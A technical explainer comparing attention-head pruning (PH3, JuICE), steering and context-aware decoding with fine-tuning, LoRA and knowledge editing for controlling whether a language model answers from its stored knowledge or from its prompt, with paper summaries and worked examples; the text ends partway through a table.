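# Head Pruning and Other Internal Interventions Compared with Parameter Updates for Controlling Which Knowledge a Language Model Uses

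## Where a model's answer comes from and what it would take to replace a parameter update

A language model can answer a question from its weights, which are numbers adjusted during training that store many facts about the world, or from the text in its prompt. Usually the two agree, or only one is relevant to the question. They conflict in a prompt like "The capital of France is Rome. What is the capital of France?", where the weights support Paris and the prompt supports Rome. Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) ran their experiments on prompts of this form in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*. They kept only the countries whose capital the model already got right on its own, so that they could attribute a wrong answer to the false sentence rather than to a gap in the weights.

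Parametric knowledge is what a model can recall from its weights without help from the prompt. Contextual knowledge is what the text in the prompt says. A knowledge conflict occurs when the two support different answers. Source reliance is the degree to which a model draws its answers from the prompt rather than from its weights.

How much a model should rely on the text it is given depends on the task. Minder, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, give the example of a user who pastes in a newspaper opinion piece. If the user asks for the main argument, the answer should come from the article. If the user then asks for criticisms of that argument, the model has to draw on what it learned in training, because an opinion piece can present misleading claims as fact.

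Developers can control which source of knowledge a model relies on in two broad ways. A parameter update changes the weights, through further training or a computed edit. An internal intervention leaves the trained weights as they are and changes the activations, the intermediate numbers the model computes as it runs.

### From prompt to answer

Current language models are mostly transformers. A transformer splits the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each one into a vector. That vector then passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds its output to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream. At any point it is simply the sum of the original token vector and everything that earlier layers have added. For one token position, a layer does this:

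new residual stream = old residual stream + attention output + feed-forward output

The attention part moves information between positions through parallel units called attention heads. Each head computes a "value" vector at every position it can access, takes a weighted average of those vectors (the weights set how much the current position draws on each one), and multiplies the result by its own block of an output matrix, W_O. The head then adds the product to the residual stream. GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model that Jin and colleagues analyzed, has 1,200 heads. The feed-forward part works on one position at a time, and researchers often treat it as the place where a model stores facts.

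After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream at the final position into one score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities, and the odds between any two tokens depend only on the difference between their logits.

Because attention heads add their outputs, a researcher can estimate how much each one raises a given answer's score. Jin and colleagues found that when a prompt conflicts with what the model has stored, some heads in the middle and late layers promote the stored answer (memory heads) and others promote the answer in the prompt (context heads). These labels describe what a head does in a particular test, and the same head may do something different on other prompts.

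### Five methods

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on chosen examples. Full fine-tuning can change every weight, so it produces a second model as large as the first.

*LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced low-rank adaptation, a form of fine-tuning that uses fewer resources. The method freezes a weight matrix W₀ and trains two thin matrices, B and A, so that the layer computes W₀x + BAx instead of W₀x. The pair is called an adapter, and its rank is the narrow dimension that B and A share. In one GPT-3 configuration, LoRA reduced the file stored for each task from 350 GB to 35 MB.

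Knowledge editing changes a model's weights to try to alter one stored fact and leave the rest alone. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes the widely used "locate-then-edit" method. It first finds the layer and token where changing the activations most effectively steers the answer, often a feed-forward layer and the last token of the subject's name. It then solves for a weight change that maps the activation for that subject to the new answer while having almost no effect on the activations for other subjects.

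Head pruning, also called zero-ablation, sets the output of chosen attention heads to zero. Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, expressed it as a mask that multiplies each head's output by 0 or 1. In one part of a translation model, they removed each of 96 heads separately, and only 8 of the removals changed the score by a statistically significant amount. They were interested in redundancy and speed, while Jin and colleagues use a pruning method called PH3 to change which source of knowledge the model relies on.

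Steering adds a vector to the activations, or sets their value along a chosen direction. In the simplest case, a layer that computes Wh + b instead computes Wh + b + mv, where v is the direction and m is a strength the developer picks.

### Choosing a source, changing a fact, removing content

Controlling a model's knowledge can mean any of three tasks, and success at one is weak evidence of success at the others.

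Choosing between sources means controlling whether the model gives the answer in its weights (Paris) or the one in the prompt (Rome), while both remain available. Changing a stored fact means that the model gives the new answer even when the prompt contains no passage. Removing stored content means that no prompt can bring out the old answer. Changing and removing need different scoring, even on the same measure. *Knowledge Localization* (2024) treats "update" and "erasure" as separate settings, where a high rate of the target answer counts as success for an update and as failure for an erasure.

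An example with invented numbers shows why pruning belongs to the task of choosing. Suppose that in the France prompt one memory head adds 3.0 to the logit for Paris, and one context head adds 2.5 to the logit for Rome. The rest of the network adds nothing to either city and gives Lyon −2.0. The percentages below compare only Paris and Rome.

| Invented example | Paris logit | Rome logit | Lyon logit | Paris | Rome |
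|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pruning | 3.0 | 2.5 | −2.0 | 62% | 38% |
| Memory head pruned | 0 | 2.5 | −2.0 | 8% | 92% |
| Context head pruned | 3.0 | 0 | −2.0 | 95% | 5% |
| Both pruned | 0 | 0 | −2.0 | 50% | 50% |

One prune changes the answer from Paris by a narrow margin to Rome by a wide one. None of the four rows yields Lyon, because pruning only removes terms from a sum and no term in this sum favours Lyon. In real networks, early heads feed later ones, so pruning a head that suppresses Lyon could make the model answer Lyon, but only if Lyon already had support elsewhere in the network. A developer who needs an answer that neither the weights nor the prompt supports therefore cannot get it by pruning.

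The same example shows how a pruned model can look like an edited one. Without the memory head, the model answers Rome, as it would after an edit that changed the capital of France to Rome. But the pruned model gives that answer only because the prompt contains the false sentence. If that sentence were removed, only the edited model would still answer Rome.

Steering can add something, so it doesn't have this limit. A strong enough vector that raises the logit for Lyon will make the model answer Lyon. But a constant vector is the same for every prompt, so it will also raise that logit when the question is about Italy or Japan. The effect of an edit depends on the subject, and is large for France but close to zero for other countries. To get the same result from a constant vector, something else would have to detect questions about the capital of France and apply the vector only to those.

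### Why the line between the families is not sharp

Some interventions on activations are equivalent to weight updates. Elhage and colleagues show that an attention layer's output is a sum with one term per head, where each term is the head's result multiplied by its own block of the output matrix W_O. Setting either the result or the block to zero removes the term, so a developer who prunes a head on every input could get identical outputs by zeroing its block in the weights. A head typically has 64 or 128 dimensions, so the weight change has at most that rank, and a LoRA adapter of the same rank on W_O could reproduce the prune exactly.

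Constant steering can also be written as a parameter update. *Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that Wh + b + mv equals Wh + (b + mv), so adding a fixed vector at every position is the same as changing the layer's bias, or giving the layer one if it has none. The paper also compares local weight changes, LoRA adapters and steering vectors, trained on two models of 7 and 9 billion parameters and applied at varying strengths. All three produced similar curves. At small strengths, the model's preference for the target concept grew roughly in proportion to the strength. Its ability to produce a coherent, on-task reply was best near zero strength and fell as the strength moved away from zero in either direction. Steering is therefore not uniquely prone to breaking a model when applied too strongly.

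Some methods fall between internal interventions and parameter updates. (IA)³, for example, multiplies a model's keys, values and feed-forward activations by learned vectors, which sounds like an intervention, but developers classify it as fine-tuning. *Scute* (Walker and Baraniuk, 2026) shows that each of these rescalings is equivalent to rescaling the columns of a weight matrix. In a model where every head has its own value vectors, setting the part of the value multiplier that applies to one head to zero would prune that head.

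Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, found that a small change to a feed-forward layer's weights has, to a first approximation, largely the same effect as a small change to its activations. They then trained activation changes that depend on the input and act at the end of each layer. Average accuracy came within 0.2% to 0.9% of full fine-tuning, with trainable parameters equal to only 0.04% of the model's parameter count. The two methods cannot express all the same functions, because fine-tuning the feed-forward weights changes only the feed-forward output, whereas steering at the end of the layer acts on the sum of that output and the residual stream that bypasses it. Training the two together beat either alone by up to 3.8%. These results are good evidence that a model can learn a lot through changes to its activations, but weaker evidence about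 source reliance, because the target was accuracy on ordinary tasks and the interventions needed training data just as fine-tuning does.

Pruning and steering still differ from fine-tuning in two practical ways. First, researchers usually choose which heads to prune or which direction to steer in by measuring activations on contrasting prompts, whereas fine-tuning follows the gradient of a training objective. This difference is less clear for Adila and colleagues' steering, which is trained. Second, a developer can turn an intervention on for one request and off for the next, which is not possible with a fixed change to the weights.

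Adapters can also switch source reliance per request. Hu and colleagues noted that a developer can merge an adapter into the weights, which adds no delay, or keep it separate and choose one for each input. Serving software now routinely keeps adapters separate. *InfiniLoRA* (2026) describes how the software computes the shared layer once for a whole batch of requests and adds the output of each request's own adapter. An unmerged adapter thus changes activations during the run and leaves the base weights alone, as an intervention does. The ability to switch source reliance per request is therefore not by itself a reason to prefer pruning or steering to fine-tuning.

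### Reliability, locality and cost

Reliability is how often a control has its intended effect across phrasings, relations, conflict types and models. The editing literature uses the word more narrowly. *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors* (2025) calls an edit reliable if the model gives the new answer to the exact input the edit targeted, and counts success on rewordings separately as generalisability. The broad sense matters more for source reliance, because a control that works for capital cities in one sentence pattern is of little use in a system that reads whole documents. An intervention could replace a parameter update by this measure only if it succeeded about as often on the same conflicts, including kinds of conflict not used to find the intervention.

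Locality is how little a control changes behaviour it was not meant to change. Even very reliable methods can have poor locality. *KLOD* (2026) tested two fine-tuning methods for editing that scored high on reliability and generalisability, but their locality collapsed on CounterFact, a standard set of false facts for editing experiments. KLOD's own method, built to protect locality, scored higher than both but still reached only 29.45 out of 100 for locality on CounterFact with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model.

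Locality scores can penalise an edit for errors the model already made. The usual test asks the edited model unrelated questions and marks its replies against an answer key. Liu and colleagues checked the key for ZsRE, another common test set, against an unedited 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and found that the model's answers matched it on only about 33% of the questions. They propose comparing the model's output probabilities before and after the change instead, without an answer key. This measure works equally well for pruning and steering because it does not depend on how the model was changed. To match a parameter update on locality, an intervention would have to shift unrelated behaviour no more than the update does, including behaviour on ordinary prompts where the sources agree and on tasks that do not involve recall. Jin and colleagues concede that the heads they prune may have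 other functions, and they do not examine how pruning affects the model's general abilities.

Controlling a model takes resources to find the control, run it and redo the work when the model changes. For a square layer 4,096 units wide, a steering vector holds 4,096 numbers, against 65,536 for a rank-8 adapter and nearly 16.8 million for the full matrix. But storage is seldom the only resource that matters. With 256 requests in a batch, *LoRazor* (2026) measured a rise in the time per generation step from 21.91 to 48.82 milliseconds on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model as the number of different adapters went from 8 to 128. Merging an adapter into the model's weights avoids that delay, but the adapter can then no longer be switched on or off for each request. An intervention would replace an update on resource grounds if the search for heads or directions, the extra computation per request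 and the upkeep together took no more resources than the training, storage and serving they saved.

Whether pruning can replace fine-tuning can depend on the task. Pruning might match fine-tuning at choosing between sources, but it is too unreliable for changing a stored fact, however few resources it needs, unless the new fact is also in the prompt. Removing knowledge is harder still, because an intervention that leaves the weights unchanged leaves the knowledge in them, and anyone who has the weights can switch the intervention off.

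## Pruning memory heads and context heads: the PH3 experiments

PH3 grew out of an earlier experiment that adjusted one attention head at a time. In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) gave models a false capital for a country and then asked for the capital, as in "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:". They paired 248 countries with one another's capitals to build about 63,000 prompts, and ran them on Pythia and GPT-2 models of up to 2.8 billion parameters.

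The PH3 experiments used head attribution to find the memory heads and context heads. This method multiplies each head's output by the matrix that converts the final residual stream into logits, which gives the head's direct contribution to the logit of each answer. For example, a head favours the stored answer if it adds more to the logit for Warsaw (the stored answer) than to the logit for London (the answer in the context). The method misses heads that affect the answer indirectly, through later heads.

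In Pythia-1.4B, which has 384 heads, the researchers used 200 examples to pick one memory head and one context head. They then multiplied the chosen head's value vectors by a constant, α. Setting α to 1 leaves the head unchanged, setting it to 0 prunes the head, and a negative α makes the head subtract what it would normally add. The best result came from reversing the memory head rather than pruning it, with α set to −0.7. Over the full set of prompts, answers from the prompt rose from 26% to 86.2% and stored answers fell from 43% to 4%.

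Pushing the model toward its stored answers was much harder. Turning up the memory head raised the share of stored answers only from 43% to 50%. Yu and colleagues suggest that adjusting attention may not be the way to get a larger gain, since feed-forward layers seem to hold the facts.

The control also failed to carry over to other kinds of fact. With the same heads and values of α on CounterFact, which covers people, products and dates as well as places, the model gave fewer stored answers, fewer prompt answers and more invalid ones. This may be because the words that the memory head's weights promote most strongly are largely geographical, which suggests that the head is more like a store of geography than a general switch between memory and prompt.

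### Tracing the conflict to heads in the later layers

Before intervening on anything, Jin and colleagues looked for where in the network the two answers come together. They analyzed GPT-2 XL and the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, using the France-and-Rome prompts.

The researchers first tested whole blocks. For one part of the prompt at a time (such as the country in the false sentence or the final token), they set the attention or feed-forward output to zero across a window of five layers and measured how much the probability of the model's original answer changed. Early feed-forward blocks had a large effect on this probability, while late ones had almost none. At the final token, where the model produces its answer, the attention blocks in the middle and late layers were crucial.

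A second measurement supported the same conclusion. The researchers converted each block's output at the final token directly into words and counted how often the top word matched the model's eventual answer. Attention blocks produced a match far more often than feed-forward blocks, mostly in layers 24 to 48 of the 48-layer GPT-2 XL.

This part of the account also holds for newer models. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) decoded the residual stream layer by layer in 31 models, including the Qwen3 and Ministral-3 families, and found that the model's stored answer and the answer in the prompt separate decisively only in the second half of the network. The test does not show which heads are involved.

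Next, Jin and colleagues blocked attention from the final token to one part of the prompt at a time, across nine layers. Information about the question arrived first. Blocking the relation ("capital of") hurt the model's predictions in the early to middle layers, and blocking the country hurt them in slightly later layers. The false sentence affected the answer in layers after that. When the model was going to answer Paris, blocking its attention to "Rome" made Paris more likely, while blocking its attention to "France" in the false sentence made Paris less likely. The model was apparently retrieving the stored answer from the country's name and copying the competing answer from the false capital in around the same layers.

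When GPT-2 XL was given a true sentence and a false one together, it chose the true answer 97.6% of the time. But blocking attention showed that it had stopped retrieving Paris from the country's name and was copying it from the true sentence. So if the prompt contains the correct answer, a model giving that answer is weak evidence that it used its memory.

Blocking attention affects every head in the window, so it can't be used to identify which heads are responsible. To find them, Jin and colleagues used a gradient method from Michel and colleagues, scoring each head by how sensitive the model's loss was to that head's output. They called the top 5% for the stored answer memory heads and the top 5% for the prompt answer context heads. When they decoded the heads' outputs into words, the two groups differed significantly in how often they produced each answer.

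### How PH3 scores and prunes heads

A gradient score has a weakness, which is that it mixes a head's own effect with the influence of other heads. PH3 (Pruning Head via PatH PatcHing) replaces it with path patching, which changes one head while holding the others still. To score how much a head supports the prompt's answer, PH3 takes three steps:

1. Run the model on the original prompt ("The capital of France is Rome. What is the capital of France?") and record the activation of every head.
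2. Run it on an altered prompt in which a placeholder token stands in for "Rome", and record the activations again.
3. Run the original prompt once more with every head held at its value from step 1, except the head under test, which takes its value from step 2.

The score is the change in the prompt answer's lead over the stored answer:

S_c(h) = E[(P_original(Rome) − P_original(Paris)) − (P_patched(Rome) − P_patched(Paris))]

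Here E is the average over all the prompts, and P is the model's output score for an answer. In an invented example, Rome leads Paris by 1.0 in the original run and by only 0.2 after the patch. The score is 0.8, so the head was increasing Rome's lead. If the lead instead grows to 1.9, the score is −0.9, so the head was reducing it.

The score for the stored answer, S_m, works the same way with two changes. The placeholder replaces "France" in both sentences while "Rome" stays, and the formula measures the lead of Paris over Rome.

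To make a model answer from the prompt, PH3 ranks the heads by S_c and prunes those with the lowest scores. To make it answer from memory, PH3 does the same with S_m. Jin and colleagues chose the share of heads to prune, k, from 1%, 3%, 5%, 7%, 9% and 15% using 200 development examples. Usually 5% worked well for conflicts and 3% for open-domain questions. In GPT-2 XL, 5% is 60 heads, whereas Yu and colleagues had adjusted one. The search takes a lot of compute because each head needs its own patched run.

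The extra work does seem to pay off. When Jin and colleagues pruned by gradient score instead, the eight models in their main experiment gave the stored answer to 72.1% of World Capital questions on average, against 93.7% with path patching. In the other direction the gradient method reached 55.5% prompt answers, barely above the 50.3% without any control, and path patching reached 88.8%. (These averages, like the others below that the paper does not print, are arithmetic on its tables.)

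### World capitals and the claim that the heads transfer

The eight models were GPT-2 XL, GPT-J, two OPT models, two Pythia models, and the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA2. All date from 2019 to 2023, so the results show how older and mostly small models behaved. Each reply counted as the stored answer, the prompt answer or neither.

On World Capital, pruning toward memory raised the share of stored answers from 49.7% to 93.7%, and pruning toward the prompt raised the share of prompt answers from 50.3% to 88.8%. The 44-point gain toward memory is much larger than the 7 points Yu and colleagues got from their single head, though they used a different model and different prompts.

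Jin and colleagues also used the World Capital relation to find the heads with PH3. To test whether the heads work elsewhere, they kept the World Capital scores and applied the pruning to four other datasets. One, World Capital D, covers the same facts but states the false capital in a longer passage that GPT-3.5 wrote. The other three cover a place's official language, a city's country, and a country's continent. From the results, they conclude that PH3 identifies universal memory and context heads.

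The averages for pruning toward memory give that conclusion only partial support:

| Test set | Stored answers before | Stored answers after | Prompt answers after | Neither after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World Capital | 49.7% | 93.7% | 3.0% | 3.4% |
| World Capital D | 62.3% | 88.2% | 5.3% | 6.5% |
| Official Language | 27.2% | 71.2% | 12.6% | 16.2% |
| Country | 37.5% | 54.7% | 41.3% | 4.1% |
| Continent | 28.4% | 54.9% | 32.2% | 12.9% |

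The World Capital D row leaves out OPT-2.7B, because the paper appears to have swapped that model's stored and prompt figures.

The Official Language results are the best evidence for transfer. The gain of 44 points equals the gain on World Capital, even though the pruned heads were identified on another relation. On Country, the average gain was 17 points, and the pruned models still gave the prompt's answer about 41% of the time. Pythia-6.9B barely changed on Country, going from 41.3% to 41.8%.

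Weakening one answer by pruning helps the other only if the other has enough support of its own. Some pruned models gave one answer less often without giving the other much more often. Before pruning, LLaMA2-13B gave the prompt's answer to 93.3% of the Continent questions and the stored answer to 5.6%. Pruning to favor the stored answer cut prompt answers to 45.4% but raised stored answers only to 11.9%, so about 43% of replies were neither. On the same relation, pruning to favor the prompt's answer instead reduced OPT-1.3B's prompt answers from 80.8% to 44.1%, and over half of its replies were then neither answer.

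All three of the new relations are also about geography. Yu and colleagues' head failed outside geography, and the PH3 conflict tests cover only geography, so those tests can't show that the heads are universal. Other studies of factual recall suggest that heads vary in how widely they apply. *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) describes a head in the smallest GPT-2 model that maps countries to capitals and is inactive on other tasks. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) describes heads that respond to any factual prompt and extract irrelevant attributes when the prompt is about a relation they don't match. A pruned set containing both sorts of heads would transfer to some relations and not others, which fits the table, though nobody has shown that this is the cause.

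Another gap is that Jin and colleagues gave only one question template for each relation, and the template strongly affects whether a model relies on its stored knowledge or the prompt. Fouilhé and colleagues kept the false sentence fixed and changed only how the prompt asked for the capital. Qwen3-14B gave the stored answer 0% of the time when the prompt used the question-and-answer form from Yu and colleagues' experiment, and 95% of the time when it ended with "Of course, the capital of [country] is". The difference was only 7 to 16 points in the GPT-2 models, but it reached 90 points in Pythia-12B, one of the eight PH3 models. A change of wording can therefore move a model further than pruning did. Fouilhé and colleagues did not repeat the head interventions, so it is unclear how a PH3-pruned model would respond to the same rewordings. Other researchers have since found that heads can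 switch roles when the conflict changes slightly.

### Instructions and context-aware decoding

Jin and colleagues compared PH3 with two methods that don't require a search for heads. The first was a prompt instruction to use the given context and ignore the model's memory, or to do the reverse. The second was context-aware decoding, which Shi, Han and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Trusting Your Evidence* to make a model attend to a passage.

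Context-aware decoding runs the model twice for each token, once with the passage and once without, and combines the two sets of logits:

adjusted probabilities = softmax[(1 + α) × logits with passage − α × logits without passage]

This α differs from the one that scaled a head. At 0 it leaves the output unchanged, and larger values favour words that the passage made more likely. In the invented France example, the logits with the false sentence were 3.0 for Paris and 2.5 for Rome. Without the false sentence, the context head has nothing to copy, so Rome's logit is 0 and Paris's stays at 3.0. With α = 1, Paris gets 2 × 3.0 − 3.0 = 3.0 and Rome gets 2 × 2.5 − 0 = 5.0, so the model answers Rome.

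Shi and colleagues set α to 1 for knowledge conflicts. One of their tests, NQ-Swap, uses real search questions and replaces the correct answer in the accompanying document with a random name. The 30-billion-parameter LLaMA model answered with the replacement name 9.6% of the time with ordinary decoding and 37.7% with context-aware decoding. FLAN-T5, whose training data already included questions from the same source, gained only a few points on NQ-Swap and did slightly worse on the unaltered questions.

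The table shows how often the eight PH3 models gave the prompt's answer when each control pushed them toward it, averaged over the models and rounded:

| Test set | No control | Instruction | Context-aware decoding | PH3 | PH3 and instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World Capital | 50% | 85% | 78% | 89% | 98% |
| World Capital D | 40% | 54% | 60% | 69% | 81% |
| Official Language | 73% | 85% | 89% | 87% | 94% |
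| Country | 62% | 82% | 89% | 88% | 96% |
| Continent | 72% | 86% | 86% | 79% | 93% |

No method was consistently best. On World Capital, a one-line instruction came within 4 points of PH3. Context-aware decoding beat PH3 on all three new relations, though only narrowly on Official Language and Country. PH3 had its clearest advantage on the longer passages of World Capital D, where LLaMA2-7B gave the prompt's answer only 4.0% of the time without intervention. Pruning raised this to 73.4%, while the instruction lowered it to 2.2%. On the same passages, however, LLaMA2-13B reached 98.8% with context-aware decoding and 75.9% with PH3.

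Combining PH3 with an instruction gave the highest average on every set. This is probably the most useful result here for a developer, because it suggests that pruning and prompting address partly different causes of the model's failure to use the prompt.

Pruning compared more favorably with the other methods when the goal was to make models use memory. Context-aware decoding, as Shi and colleagues designed it, only pushes models toward the passage. Instructing the models to ignore the passage usually made them answer from memory less often. On World Capital, the share of answers from memory fell from 49.7% to 20.8% on average, and from 60.6% to 0.4% in LLaMA2-13B. Most of these models had not been trained to follow instructions, so the result may not apply to current models that have.

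A simpler way to get a stored answer is to delete the passage. On World Capital, deletion would have scored 100% by construction, because each model could already answer the questions without the passage. Pruning toward memory is useful only if the developer can't remove the misleading text, perhaps because the same document contains other information the model needs.

### Retrieved passages, fine-tuning and side effects

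The conflict tests use false statements that the researchers wrote. To test something closer to ordinary use, Jin and colleagues gave three of the models 1,000 questions from Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. Each question came with five retrieved passages, at least one of them relevant. They measured recall, which is whether the reply contains the correct answer.

| Model | No control | Instruction | Context-aware decoding | PH3, k = 1% | PH3, k = 3% | PH3, k = 5% | PH3, k = 3%, and instruction |
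|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 45.6 | 47.6 | 44.5 | 47.1 | 52.2 | 49.4 | 54.0 |
| GPT-J | 54.8 | 57.4 | 55.0 | 57.5 | 58.6 | 56.3 | 59.6 |
| OPT-2.7B | 51.4 | 54.1 | 50.2 | 53.5 | 55.4 | 54.0 | 56.7 |

Pruning 3% of the heads helped all three models, with an average gain of 4.8 points and the largest gain in GPT-2 XL. The paper attributes a 6.2-point gain to PH3, but that figure matches the column for PH3 combined with an instruction.

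The best amount of pruning for real questions differed from the best amount for the conflict tests. At 5%, GPT-2 XL fell back from 52.2 to 49.4, and GPT-J and OPT-2.7B did no better than with the instruction alone. A developer who tuned k on false capitals would have lost some of the benefit on real questions.

Jin and colleagues ran no fine-tuned baseline, so their paper can't show whether pruning works as well as a parameter update for controlling which source a model uses. In *CUB*, Hagström, Kim and colleagues (2025) later ran the same tests on PH3 and fine-tuning. They scored how often a model gave the passage's answer when the passage was relevant, and how often its answer stayed the same when an irrelevant passage was added. They rate both PH3 and fine-tuning as highly demanding to set up.

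On Pythia-6.9B, PH3 was better than fine-tuning at getting the model to answer from synthetic passages, but about 3 points worse with more realistic ones. With one-sentence false facts from CounterFact, the unmodified model gave the passage's answer 56.5% of the time. Fine-tuning raised that to 65.1%, PH3 to 89.7% and a better prompt to 99.6%. Hagström and colleagues warn that such scores are inflated, partly because the default CounterFact prompt contains no instructions, a fault that any method can easily correct. With altered Wikipedia passages from Natural Questions, the unmodified model scored 43.9%, PH3 46.3% and fine-tuning 49.6%.

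Hagström and colleagues also tested for a side effect of pruning, a subject the PH3 paper calls "unexplored". They did not measure general abilities, but they did measure how a model pruned to use its prompt responds to an irrelevant sentence. On CounterFact, Pythia-6.9B kept its original answer 91.5% of the time without intervention and 62.4% after pruning. For GPT-2 XL, the rate fell from 81.0% to 44.8%. Fine-tuning changed each model's rate by only about 2 points. Pruning had made these models more likely to follow the text in the prompt, even when it was irrelevant to the question.

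## Heads that change role with the prompt: the JuICE experiments

PH3 works only if the heads it prunes keep the same role in other prompts. Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, tested this by giving models the same false fact in two forms. A substitution conflict is one false sentence, such as "The name of the capital city of France is Beijing." A coherent conflict is a fluent passage that supports the false answer, such as one describing Beijing as the heart of France and a magnet for visitors.

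The models answered correctly much less often after a false passage than after a false sentence. Across six kinds of fact, Gemma-2b answered 78.1% of questions correctly with no false text in the prompt, 11.3% after a false sentence and 0.2% after a false passage.

### One head, both sources

Li and colleagues pruned Gemma-2b's heads one at a time on prompts about world capitals, and ranked the heads by how much pruning each one raised the probability of the prompt's answer under substitution conflict. They then pruned each of the top four heads separately under coherent conflict. The table shows how each prune changed the probability of each answer.

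| Head (layer, number) | Prompt answer, false sentence | Prompt answer, false passage | Stored answer, false sentence | Stored answer, false passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 0 | +0.18 | +0.04 | −0.03 | −0.03 |
| 15, 6 | +0.16 | +0.08 | −0.04 | −0.04 |
| 9, 3 | +0.13 | −0.17 | −0.08 | +0.09 |
| 13, 5 | +0.11 | −0.13 | −0.03 | +0.07 |

After a false sentence, pruning any of the four heads made the prompt's answer more likely, so all four had been promoting the stored answer. That makes them memory heads in the sense used so far, although Li and colleagues call them context heads, apparently because pruning them favours the context. After a false passage, two of the four promoted the prompt's answer instead. Pruning head 9, 3, for example, made that answer less likely. A developer who pruned all four to make a model follow its documents would therefore remove two heads that were helping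 it do so whenever the document was a fluent passage.

Li and colleagues conclude that the same influential head can promote either the model's stored knowledge or information from the context, depending on the prompt. A head computes its output from the residual stream, and a longer passage changes what earlier layers have added to it.

The JuICE experiments found the same instability in larger parts of the network by zeroing each attention block, feed-forward block and whole layer in Gemma's 26 layers. Only six attention blocks and one feed-forward block raised the probability of the stored answer in all three conditions when zeroed, and no whole layer did. Nearly every removal made the stored answer less likely when there was no conflict and more likely under coherent conflict. When a model is almost certain of a false answer, damage nearly anywhere may shift some probability back to the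 true one, so an improvement under coherent conflict is weak evidence that the pruned part specialised in reading the prompt.

### When helpful prunes cancel out

Another problem is that pruning more heads together can weaken the effect. Li and colleagues used a small share of the world-capital questions to find heads that, when pruned alone, raised the stored answer's probability under coherent conflict. They then pruned the best of these together on the remaining questions. The average probability of the stored answer rose from 0.03 with no pruning to 0.12 with one head pruned and 0.24 with three, but fell back to 0.14 with ten.

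Each head's score came from an otherwise intact model. Once a developer prunes an early head, later heads receive different input and may behave differently, so their scores may no longer apply. Tuning the number of heads on development examples, as Jin and colleagues did, guards against pruning too many but doesn't correct the order in which they are pruned.

In a related effect called self-repair, other parts of a network make up for a missing one. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, removed one attention layer at a time while models recalled facts, and found that another layer often compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, a technique that randomly disables parts of a network during training and so might be expected to produce such backups.

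*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found the same effect for individual heads, across model sizes and families. When the researchers replaced a head's output, the answer's logit often fell by less than the head's direct contribution. The repair was incomplete, and it occurred even for some heads in the last layer, which have no later attention layer to compensate for them. Layer normalisation partly explains this. It rescales the residual stream before the model uses it, so removing one term can enlarge the effect of the others.

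Self-repair also makes backup heads hard to find. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) examined GPT-2 small on sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the model has to supply "Mary". Earlier work had identified three main heads and eight backups for this task. Pruning heads one at a time identified the backups with a score of only 0.60, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score rose to 0.94 once the researchers had removed the three main heads. PH3 also tests heads one at a time, so it could miss backups in the same way.

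*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that the opposition to a head is often already present in the intact model, so some apparent repair may come from losing that opposition rather than from a backup switching on. Suppose one head adds 3 to an answer's logit and a later head responds by subtracting 1. Removing the first head also stops the subtraction, so the logit falls by 2 rather than 3.

Both accounts explain why pruning a head can have less effect than its direct contribution suggests. Incomplete repair would make extra prunes less useful, but it would not by itself explain why the last seven prunes in Gemma were harmful. That harm fits better with heads changing roles after other heads are removed.

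### Running the model twice

JuICE, short for Just Run Twice, is Li and colleagues' attempt to deal with both problems. It selects heads that help in every type of conflict, then uses a second run to limit the interference between changes. To make a model answer from memory, it works as follows:

1. Take four examples about world capitals and write each as a plain question, a substitution conflict and a coherent conflict.
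2. Scale each head's output up and down, one head at a time, and record how the probability of the correct answer changes in each condition.
3. Discard any head that makes the correct answer less likely in any condition. Add up the scores of the rest, and keep the best heads to strengthen and the best to weaken. Li and colleagues kept five of each in the smaller models and ten in the larger ones.
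4. Run the new prompt through the unmodified model and save the outputs of the chosen heads.
5. Run the prompt again, adding a multiple of the saved output to each chosen head:

new output = output in the second run + β × output saved from the first run

The multiplier β is positive for heads to strengthen and negative for heads to weaken. If β is −1 and nothing earlier in the network has changed, the two terms cancel and the result is ordinary pruning. If β is −1 but changes to earlier heads have altered this head's output, JuICE subtracts the original output and keeps the difference.

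Four examples are enough to choose the heads, but Li and colleagues also needed a validation set to choose β. They tried values up to 5 for strengthening heads and down to −3 for weakening them. The second run adds computation to every request.

### A two-layer model in which pruning fails

To explain why deletion in one pass can fail, Li and colleagues built a two-layer transformer with one head per layer. It performs two tasks, both triggered by a query word. One is to recall the stored answer for a subject in the prompt. The other is to copy the word that followed an earlier appearance of the query word, if there was one.

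The first head gives each position a record of the word before it. The second head uses those records to find the word to copy, and it also looks for the subject and retrieves the stored answer. The second head is therefore a context head and a memory head at once. In a prompt of T tokens that contains both a subject and a word to copy, the logits are approximately:

prompt answer = C₃ × exp(C₁) / [exp(C₁) + exp(C₂) + T − 2]

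stored answer = C₄ × exp(C₂) / [exp(C₁) + exp(C₂) + T − 2]

C₁ sets how strongly the second head attends to the word to copy, and C₂ sets how strongly it attends to the subject. C₃ and C₄ set how strongly the head promotes the answer it gets from each. The prompt's answer scores higher when C₃ × exp(C₁) is larger than C₄ × exp(C₂).

For an invented example, let exp(C₁) be 60, exp(C₂) be 20, T be 22, and C₃ and C₄ both be 10.

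| Invented example | Prompt answer logit | Stored answer logit |
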